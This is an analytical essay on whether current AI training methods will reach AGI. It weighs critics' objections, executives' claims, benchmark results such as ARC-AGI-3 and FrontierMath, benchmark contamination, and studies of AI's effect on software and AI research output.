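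The most widely used version compares a model's attempts at the same problem. Suppose two of a model's eight attempts are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The training program makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its model R1 in 2025, and the model began to stop and reconsider its work without being shown how. But if all eight attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

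This limit has led some researchers to argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. A common test is to give the original model and the trained one many attempts at each problem and compare how many problems each solves. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes such a test on a model with 14 billion parameters. Training raised the success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but with 64 attempts the original model solved more problems than the trained one. The experiment was far too small to justify the write-up's description of the answer as "decisive". It used only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, more than the whole single-attempt gain.

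Studies of what changes during training give better evidence for the same view. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work showing that untrained models can already backtrack and check their answers, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. In one case, starting the model's answer with a word such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from training.

On the other side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can combine simple skills into chains of reasoning that the original model never produced. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the problem about 60 per cent of the time. For anyone who wants the problem solved, the model has gained an ability, even if training only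 sharpened ten skills it already had.

This argument is persuasive for tasks that break down into steps the model can already sometimes do, but weaker when the model cannot do an essential step at all. Pretraining therefore still matters. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a 2026 interview published by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, Brockman said that the stages of training multiply one another's effects, since a model with better pretraining makes fewer mistakes while it practises. He credited much of the improvement in OpenAI's models in December 2025 to better pretraining.

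### What critics say is missing

The first common complaint is that models stop learning when their training ends. An office worker who hears on Monday how the company files its invoices will still remember on Friday. A model's weights don't change in use, so it can follow the same instructions on Friday only if the software around it supplies them again. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has pressed this point.

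Developers have mostly responded by giving models better notes. Brockman told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT used to start from scratch with everyone, and that it can now remember past conversations and use a person's email and calendar. Notes work well for facts but less well for skills, just as nobody learns the violin by rereading the teacher's instructions. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, disagree about how deep the problem is. Some think developers could update a model's weights as it works but find this uneconomic, because every customer would need a separate copy and would have to start again when the next model came out. Others follow the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that anyone can turn a system trained largely by imitation into one that keeps learning. Arguments about economics can't settle whether such a system would keep learning, but a large experiment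 could.

Models also need far more examples than people do. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day for twenty years would hear about 220 million words, while Chinchilla's training text was several thousand times longer. François Chollet, who designs puzzles to test how well machines handle unfamiliar problems, treats the efficient learning of new skills as the core of intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, argues that models generalise much worse than people.

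That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because a developer pretrains a model once and can then copy it. A trained model can often pick up a new format or rule from a few examples in its instructions, and recent models have improved quickly on Chollet's puzzles. Jobs that differ from anything in the training data are harder. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that successful attempts are especially rare when a model hasn't met a field or a style of reasoning before, which leaves the model little to learn from. If a model needed thousands of graded attempts to learn each unfamiliar occupation, engineers could automate jobs one by one, but that would fall short of general intelligence.

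Yann LeCun's main objection is that text carries too little information about the physical world. He argues that machines need a model of the world to predict what will happen if, say, they push a glass off a table. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes a related complaint. According to R&D World, in an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society he mentioned systems that mislabelled the parts of an elephant and drew five hands when asked for three.

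OpenAI has bet against LeCun's view. It closed its video generator, Sora, and continued the research for robotics, while putting most of its computing power into its text-based models. Brockman said the debate over how far such models can go was over, and they would go "to AGI". When Kantrowitz asked whether the company might miss something, he answered "absolutely, yes". How much LeCun's objection matters depends on the definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves physical work out of its test, so a machine could pass without being able to pick up a glass. LeCun's argument would still apply if office work also required an understanding of the physical world, but the success of text-trained models at programming is some evidence that it often doesn't.

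Marcus's oldest complaint is that such systems are unreliable. He says he wrote in 1998 that they often fail outside the kind of material they trained on. Small error rates add up in long jobs. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, that rises to 90 per cent. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that factual accuracy was probably the largest area of AI research and that most scientists were pessimistic about solving the problem soon (AAAI, 2025).

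Engineers now let models look up documents, use calculators and run programs to check their work. Models still make mistakes, but these tools let them catch some, so a long job no longer depends on getting every step right the first time. The tools work best in software, where a failed test reveals an error, whereas a mistaken assumption in a business plan may go unnoticed for years.

The most serious gap is how to train models on tasks without checkable answers. Brockman said OpenAI had become very good at training models on tasks it could measure, starting with mathematics and programming, but had been less able to teach them things like poetry. The company's solution is to have another AI system mark the work against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes hybrid checks, in which a program tests whether code works and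 a model then judges its style.

A rubric can help with a legal memo or a medical explanation. But if the judge gives confident writing high scores even when the advice is bad, training will produce more confident writing. For decisions such as whom to hire or which research project to fund, experts may disagree about the right answer even afterwards. Definitions of AGI that cover nearly every occupation include a great deal of such work, so the lack of a reliable way to grade it would matter even if engineers solved the other problems. Brockman says the company can see how to close this gap, but he gave no evidence that would let outsiders check this.

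### Whether the laboratories would find another method

Even if the critics are right and the present method stalls, AGI may not be far away, because the laboratories could look for another method. Cal Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* argued in late 2025 that nobody had any idea how to make current systems powerful enough to build advanced computer systems on their own. A safety researcher who shares his doubts about language models replied in the comments that this was no reason to dismiss the subject. Several new approaches could appear in twenty years, and AI research in 2005 was very different from today's.

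One reader of Astral Codex Ten argues that AI companies are content to enlarge their models while that keeps working, but could all switch at once to an intensive search for a new method if it stopped. They would start with far more chips, data and skilled researchers than the developers of deep learning had.

A forecast that counts only the chance of language models leading to AGI is too pessimistic, because a different method might succeed if they fail. Suppose a forecaster gives language models a 30 per cent chance of reaching AGI by 2040, and gives a different method a 20 per cent chance of reaching it by then if language models fail. The total should be 44 per cent (30 per cent, plus a fifth of the remaining 70).

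But planning to search for a method is different from having one. Another reader points out that the companies are racing and probably already explore every approach they can, in which case a stall would free up fewer researchers than the argument assumes. Money and chips also help much more once someone has the right idea. The reply is therefore a reason to widen the range of dates and move some of the probability earlier, but not to be sure of an early date.

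### What company leaders claim to know

On 5 January 2025, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". VentureBeat (2025) and Time explained the term using different ones of OpenAI's two definitions, and a method that met one might not meet the other. Altman gave no date for AGI in the post and described no design that outsiders could examine. Two weeks later, after rumours spread that OpenAI had already built AGI, he told fans to lower their expectations a hundredfold, according to Fortune (2025).

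Brockman went further in April 2026, when he was asked whether AGI had arrived and said he was "basically like 70-80% there". The figure was his impression of how far current systems met his own idea of AGI, not a probability, and he said that where to draw the line was more a matter of feeling than of science. He expected AGI within a couple of years, meaning a system that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer but whose abilities would still be uneven. Even on his scale, the last 20 or 30 per cent could be the hardest part, since it presumably contains whatever the present method does badly.

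Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. R&D World reports that he was counting as AGI an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "0%". That doesn't refute his claim by itself, since many human employees couldn't build Nvidia either, but it shows how limited the claim was.

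All three men know things about unreleased systems or customers' plans that outsiders don't. But what they say also helps their companies raise money or sell chips, so their confidence is weak evidence unless they show the method. Marcus has said for years, correctly, that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law about computer chips, and could stop holding. His examples of failure, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, are less convincing, because both date from 2025 and later models are much more capable.

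### The AAAI survey

Researchers outside the leading companies have been much more doubtful. The AAAI report includes a survey of 475 people, of whom 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation, 19 per cent worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

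Press reports changed the survey's wording. TechSpot reported that the researchers doubted that adding more computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI, and The Decoder wrote of scaling existing systems. The survey's phrase, "current AI approaches", is broader than either description. It could include reinforcement learning or software that lets a model use other programs, so respondents may have interpreted it differently. In the same survey, 62 per cent of those who answered a question about human-level reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed would be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic. A language model that writes and runs a program already combines a neural network with symbolic methods, and it's unclear whether respondents would have counted that as a current approach.

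The 76 per cent figure may not represent all 475 respondents either. Only slightly more than 55 per cent of them answered the optional questions on reasoning, and if the AGI questions were optional too, the figure comes from a smaller group. More importantly, the survey is old. AAAI conducted it between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new and before the improvement in programming that Brockman described. Some respondents would probably answer differently now, though nobody knows how many.

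The survey is still a useful check on Altman's statement, which he made while the study was under way. Most respondents did not share his confidence that the field knew how to build AGI. But the question covered only one method and set no deadline, so a researcher could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI within ten years by another method.

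## What tests of current systems show

Benchmarks are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. They give more direct evidence of what models built with the present method can do than surveys of researchers' beliefs. Between early 2025 and late 2026, models went from failing several of the hardest benchmarks to scoring nearly perfectly on them, in one case within six months. The technology is clearly improving fast, but it is harder to say how much closer this brings AGI. In September 2026, for example, one model scored both 63 and almost 100 per cent on the same puzzles on the same day.

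### Puzzle games without instructions

Chollet's puzzles belong to the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks. In the 2019 and 2025 versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a third version, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. It consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so book knowledge is little help.

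The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that some of the people who tried each game solved it, so a typical person may well fail several.

The scoring rewards models that need few moves. For each level that a model completes, the foundation divides the number of moves a fairly good human player needed by the number the model took, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25 per cent for that level. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores nothing. A total of 63 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 63 per cent of the games. A model that finished every level with a quarter more moves than the human would score 64 per cent. One that matched the human on the first four of five levels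 but never finished the fifth would score 67 per cent.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the private games that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test commercial models. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave a top score of 0.37 per cent in March, before the foundation revised its human baseline. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

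Most of this rise probably came from models understanding more of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Squaring also makes the rise look steeper than it was. If a model cut its moves from five times the baseline to one and a quarter times, its score would go from 4 to 64 per cent.

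People don't score 100 per cent either. OpenAI has estimated from the records of play that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, whereas the blogger Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure because its model was doing badly at the time, but its estimate fits the scoring better, since scores are measured against a fairly good player's and every unfinished level counts as zero. The public games are also easier than the private ones, so Astra, with 62.7 per cent, had probably overtaken the average person.

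However, Astra's run over the 55 private games cost about $26,000, or $475 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. On these games, Astra would far exceed the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the cost of human labour.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a different harness that day, and the model scored 99.9 per cent. The table gives its scores on the private games at several settings for how much it reasons before it moves.

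| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ mainly in memory. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises a long history when space runs out.

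In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. In long games, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When they kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

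Under the Standard harness, a model is like a chess player who forgets the plan after every move and has only a few notes to work from. Such a player would lose games for reasons unrelated to chess. ARC Prize's human testers kept their memories from move to move, so in this respect the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because no company's model gets a special setup. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to win with the Standard harness.

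The gap therefore means that much of Astra's apparent trouble with the games came from forgetting, which engineers could fix without changing the model's weights. The model still had to solve the puzzles. With similar help, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, while Astra came close to 100 per cent on the harder private ones, so most of that difference must come from the model.

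With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, an eightfold rise. Widely shared reports instead compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, came from a different harness.

A harness can also include strategies for solving the test itself. Researchers at Duke University wrote one for Opus 4.6 after studying a few public games. It raised the model's score on one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent but left it at 0 on another, so its strategies were evidently useful only for certain kinds of game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. This rule is sensible because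 a customer with an unfamiliar problem could use OpenAI's memory settings but not a guide to ARC-AGI-3.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but this proved wrong within six months. It still declined to call Astra AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and the games have fixed rules, definite endings and a narrow format. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 135 puzzle games cover only a small part of that.

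### Mathematics, office work and robots

Progress in mathematics has been about as fast. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 Tier 4 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, and it later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved.

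Epoch had corrected the set in June 2026 because 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems contained errors. The two scores are not strictly comparable, so some of the rise may come from the corrections, but most of it can't. Even if Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems, more than half of its problems would have been sound, and the models of July 2025 failed nearly all of them.

Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared in early 2025, extends this kind of test to many academic subjects. It has about 2,500 questions written by experts, and the leading models at the time got fewer than one in ten right. Its questions, like FrontierMath's, have definite, known answers, so a model can do very well on both tests without showing that it can decide which questions are worth asking.

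Other benchmarks measure whether a model can carry out a job. On OSWorld 2.0, for example, a model does office tasks on a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. The meaning of such a score depends on whether unfinished tasks earn partial credit. A model that always completed nine steps of a ten-step task would score 90 per cent with partial credit and zero without it. The score without partial credit would matter more to an employer who needs the whole task done, such as filing a tax return.

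Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 benchmark in which the company Artificial Analysis had nine language models write programs to control a simulated humanoid robot. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit, but it completed only 61 of its 100 attempts. It always succeeded at playing a toy piano, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together placed five dishes in the rack.

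Better control software also improved results in a separate experiment, in which the company Robocurve had Astra direct real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. The same model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 with the improved ones, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

Results on newer tests of professional work depend just as much on the scoring rule. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). But the result came from OpenAI and included partial credit, and Astra's score covered 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. On a test that involves finding figures in spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly in all five attempts. Requiring five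 correct answers is stricter than requiring one, and more useful for anyone who plans to rely on the work.

No model leads on everything. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 topped Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability in November, with a score of 65. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness, and kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's experience, but high test scores don't rule it out.

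### Scoring AGI directly

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure progress towards AGI directly in *A Definition of AGI*. They scored AI systems in ten areas taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each area counts for a tenth of the total, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

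| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

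GPT-5 gained 18 of its 30 extra points in mathematics, reasoning, reading and writing, and general knowledge. It gained nothing in speed, storing memories or retrieving knowledge. Both models scored zero for avoiding invented facts, which is part of retrieval.

The remaining points may be much harder to get than the ones GPT-5 already had, so a score of 57 per cent does not mean that a little over half the work was done. The total also depends on the weight given to each ability. If only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted, GPT-5 would have 36 of 40 points, or 90 per cent. If storing memories counted double, it would have 57 of 110, or 52 per cent. Psychologists developed the list of abilities, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight them equally, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

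Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new, and doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average. The choice of measure can change the result a lot. With a geometric mean, for example, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 would score zero because one of its abilities is zero. This is too severe for a model that can do so much, but it reflects Reynolds's point that strength in one area doesn't always make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They say a model with 90 per cent overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

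*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that because an existing theory fixes the ten areas in advance, nobody can quietly drop the ones where a favoured model does badly. But covering ten areas is different from coping with new conditions within each one. The definition also doesn't specify whether good performance after a human prompt is enough.

GPT-5 is several generations old, so its score of 57 per cent no longer describes the best systems. As with ARC-AGI-3, a new score would depend heavily on whether the grader tested the model alone or the whole product, including the notes that chatbots now keep between conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and document searches as workarounds for a missing ability, so a strict grader might still give zero out of ten. A grader who cared only about whether the assistant remembered last week's instructions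 could give most of the points.

### Training for the test, and faulty tests

A model may score well on a test because its training data included the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. Keeping the questions private prevents simple copying, but ARC Prize found that this isn't enough. Engineers can have a model generate thousands of puzzles similar to the public ones, check its solutions automatically, and train it on the successful attempts. If the private puzzles are also similar, this training prepares the model for them even though they were never in its training data.

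ARC Prize believes that models have been trained, deliberately or not, on material from its first two ARC-AGI benchmarks. In the benchmarks' puzzles, numbers stand for colours. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or explaining the code, but the model correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This strongly suggests that its training data included a lot of ARC material, though not that it had seen the private puzzles. Repeated entries can cause a similar problem, because developers learn a little about what works from each result. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) counts about 10,000 evaluations on ARC-AGI-1 over four years of competitions.

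The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones. Developers could still train models on the general type of game, and Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was public. Guanghan Ning, who has a private benchmark of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of one Witness game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less common way. One would expect these results if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, but Witness is one person's test, and its results can't show what was in the training data.

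Faulty questions can make a model look worse than it is. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems marked by automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, mostly ones that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so the benchmark could also overstate their ability. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming problems, also found faulty problems.

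Audits of a test's answer key matter most when scores are high. If the key is wrong on 10 per cent of questions, a model that answers every question correctly should score about 90 per cent, and one that scores 97 per cent has probably learned some of the errors. A rise from 5 to 50 per cent on the same test would still be informative.

Even with better questions and accurate scores, benchmarks as a group would probably make models look closer to AGI than they are. Test designers need answers they can mark, just as engineers do for reinforcement learning, so they tend to choose the kinds of task that models are easiest to train on.

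### What a high score is evidence for

A near-perfect score on a benchmark disproves claims that such tasks were out of reach for models. The ARC-AGI series shows how often this now happens. ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, remained difficult for models for about five years. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported a best score of 3.0 per cent in May 2025, which the benchmark's designers treated as noise. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by the end of that year scored 37.6 per cent, and Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent in July 2026.

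AGI would presumably pass all these tests, but so might a system that could do little besides puzzles, mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, but *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the model was still not AGI. The score also depended on a huge amount of computation. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* puts o3's score at 53 per cent with a budget closer to that of earlier entrants.

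Passing a test is stronger evidence that a model is general if a narrower model would be less likely to pass. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is general, by some agreed definition. A general model would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time, and a narrower one 10 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is general should rise to about 70 per cent (0.19 out of 0.27). Now suppose developers have learned to train for that type of test, so that a narrower model passes 80 per cent of the time. A pass should then raise the chance to only about 23 per cent. Passing a surprise test on an unfamiliar kind of task is therefore much stronger evidence than setting another record on a well-known one.

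Failures are hard to interpret too. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8 per cent on games that ordinary people can learn in minutes. Alberto took this as a sign that such models are uneven. Lost memory turned out to explain much of the low score, though even with better settings the model scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

A low score on a new benchmark is also weak evidence of how far away AGI is, because designers look for tasks that current models fail. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". As long as people can find such tasks, the best models will start near zero on a test built from them, however capable those models are. If designers searched hard and could no longer find any, that would be much better evidence of general ability than a perfect score on an existing test.

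## What AI systems do in real work and in AI research

Developers who use AI tools write far more code but release only somewhat more software. These tools are more advanced in software than in any other field, so software is a good place to see what models do when nobody has written the task and the answer in advance. Similarly, in AI research, agents (models that work through a harness for hours or days) can do all the programming in a project and still fail to answer its research question. A model that could do the whole job might speed up the development of later models, so the date of AGI may depend partly on how long this limitation lasts.

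### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

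Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of the rise may have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither of them statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. That is plausible, since the gain kept rising for nine months after a developer started, but developers also chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact figure is uncertain.

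Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while output per developer rose about 1.7 times.

Much of the extra work fell to reviewers, who each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. At least one human reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while an AI system reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. Yet developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it would not show slower damage,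 such as code that is hard to maintain.

The company also offered unusually favourable conditions, with no limit on employees' use of AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its results as closer to an upper bound than an average. Even there, adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in code projects begun since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, too small an increase to distinguish from no effect.

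### Why more code need not mean more software

A merged pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains from AI tools, starting with the first line written and ending with the finished release. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who used every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

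| Stage of the work | Output compared with similar developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

The often-quoted 180 per cent rise in coding activity refers to commits, while releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had risen overall, though by very different amounts. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

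The likely reason for the shrinking gains is that people still do some of the steps. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort in the next. This number describes how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another, and 0.25 means "not easily". If the two inputs count equally, output follows this formula:

Y = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

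A is the amount of work arriving from the AI-assisted step, H is the human effort at the next step, and both start at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If A rises tenfold, or even without limit, output rises by 26 per cent. Beyond a certain point, more code only makes the queue for review longer. A product passes through several such steps, so the gain shrinks at each one.

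One way to ease a bottleneck like this is to hand reviewing to AI, as the company that He and colleagues studied did with much of its reviewing. Firms also take time to reorganise. He and colleagues point out that the computers businesses bought between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where firms changed how they worked. So we can't treat a 30 per cent rise in releases as the most that current models could achieve. But it does mean that a model can take over most of the typing in an occupation and still be far from doing the whole job, as most definitions of AGI require.

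### What the companies report about their own research

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own models, and most figures about AI's role in AI research come from those companies. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 other researchers published a joint paper that cited two such figures from Anthropic. AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from single digits in January 2025. By August, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with people only supervising, up from about 1 per cent early in the year. The 22 researchers thought that within two years AI could do most of the complex research projects that now take people months, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*. The 22 included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's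 chief scientist.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several more of the companies' measures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides an outside check, covering public AI code from 224 organisations.

| Measure | Result | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code that AI wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
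| Anthropic's research and development work that Claude led | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than people | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for its 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Speed-up from using Claude | About 4 times | Anthropic's staff, in a survey |
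| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs internal coding models | 100 times higher after six months, in July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Speed-up from using AI | 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers, in a METR survey |
| Pull requests in public AI projects with traceable AI-written code | 17% | Outside researchers |

Every row except the last is self-reported. The figures for lines of code are also the least useful, since Demirer and colleagues found that 17 times as many lines came with only 1.3 times as many releases. The 26 per cent figure is more relevant, but Anthropic's models graded work done by Anthropic's models, and a company has some freedom to decide what counts as leading. Workers' impressions are unreliable too. Early studies cited by He and colleagues found that developers liked AI tools that had little or no measurable effect, and in a 2025 trial they also cite, experienced programmers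 took 19 per cent longer with AI.

The 17 per cent is probably too low, because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace. Public projects may also differ from a leading company's private ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also found that people reviewed roughly 80 per cent of pull requests that had no traceable AI code, but less than 30 per cent of those from "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many agents at once. All these measures indicate that AI's part in the work is growing, but none of them can establish how much faster AI research has become.

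### Giving an agent a whole research question

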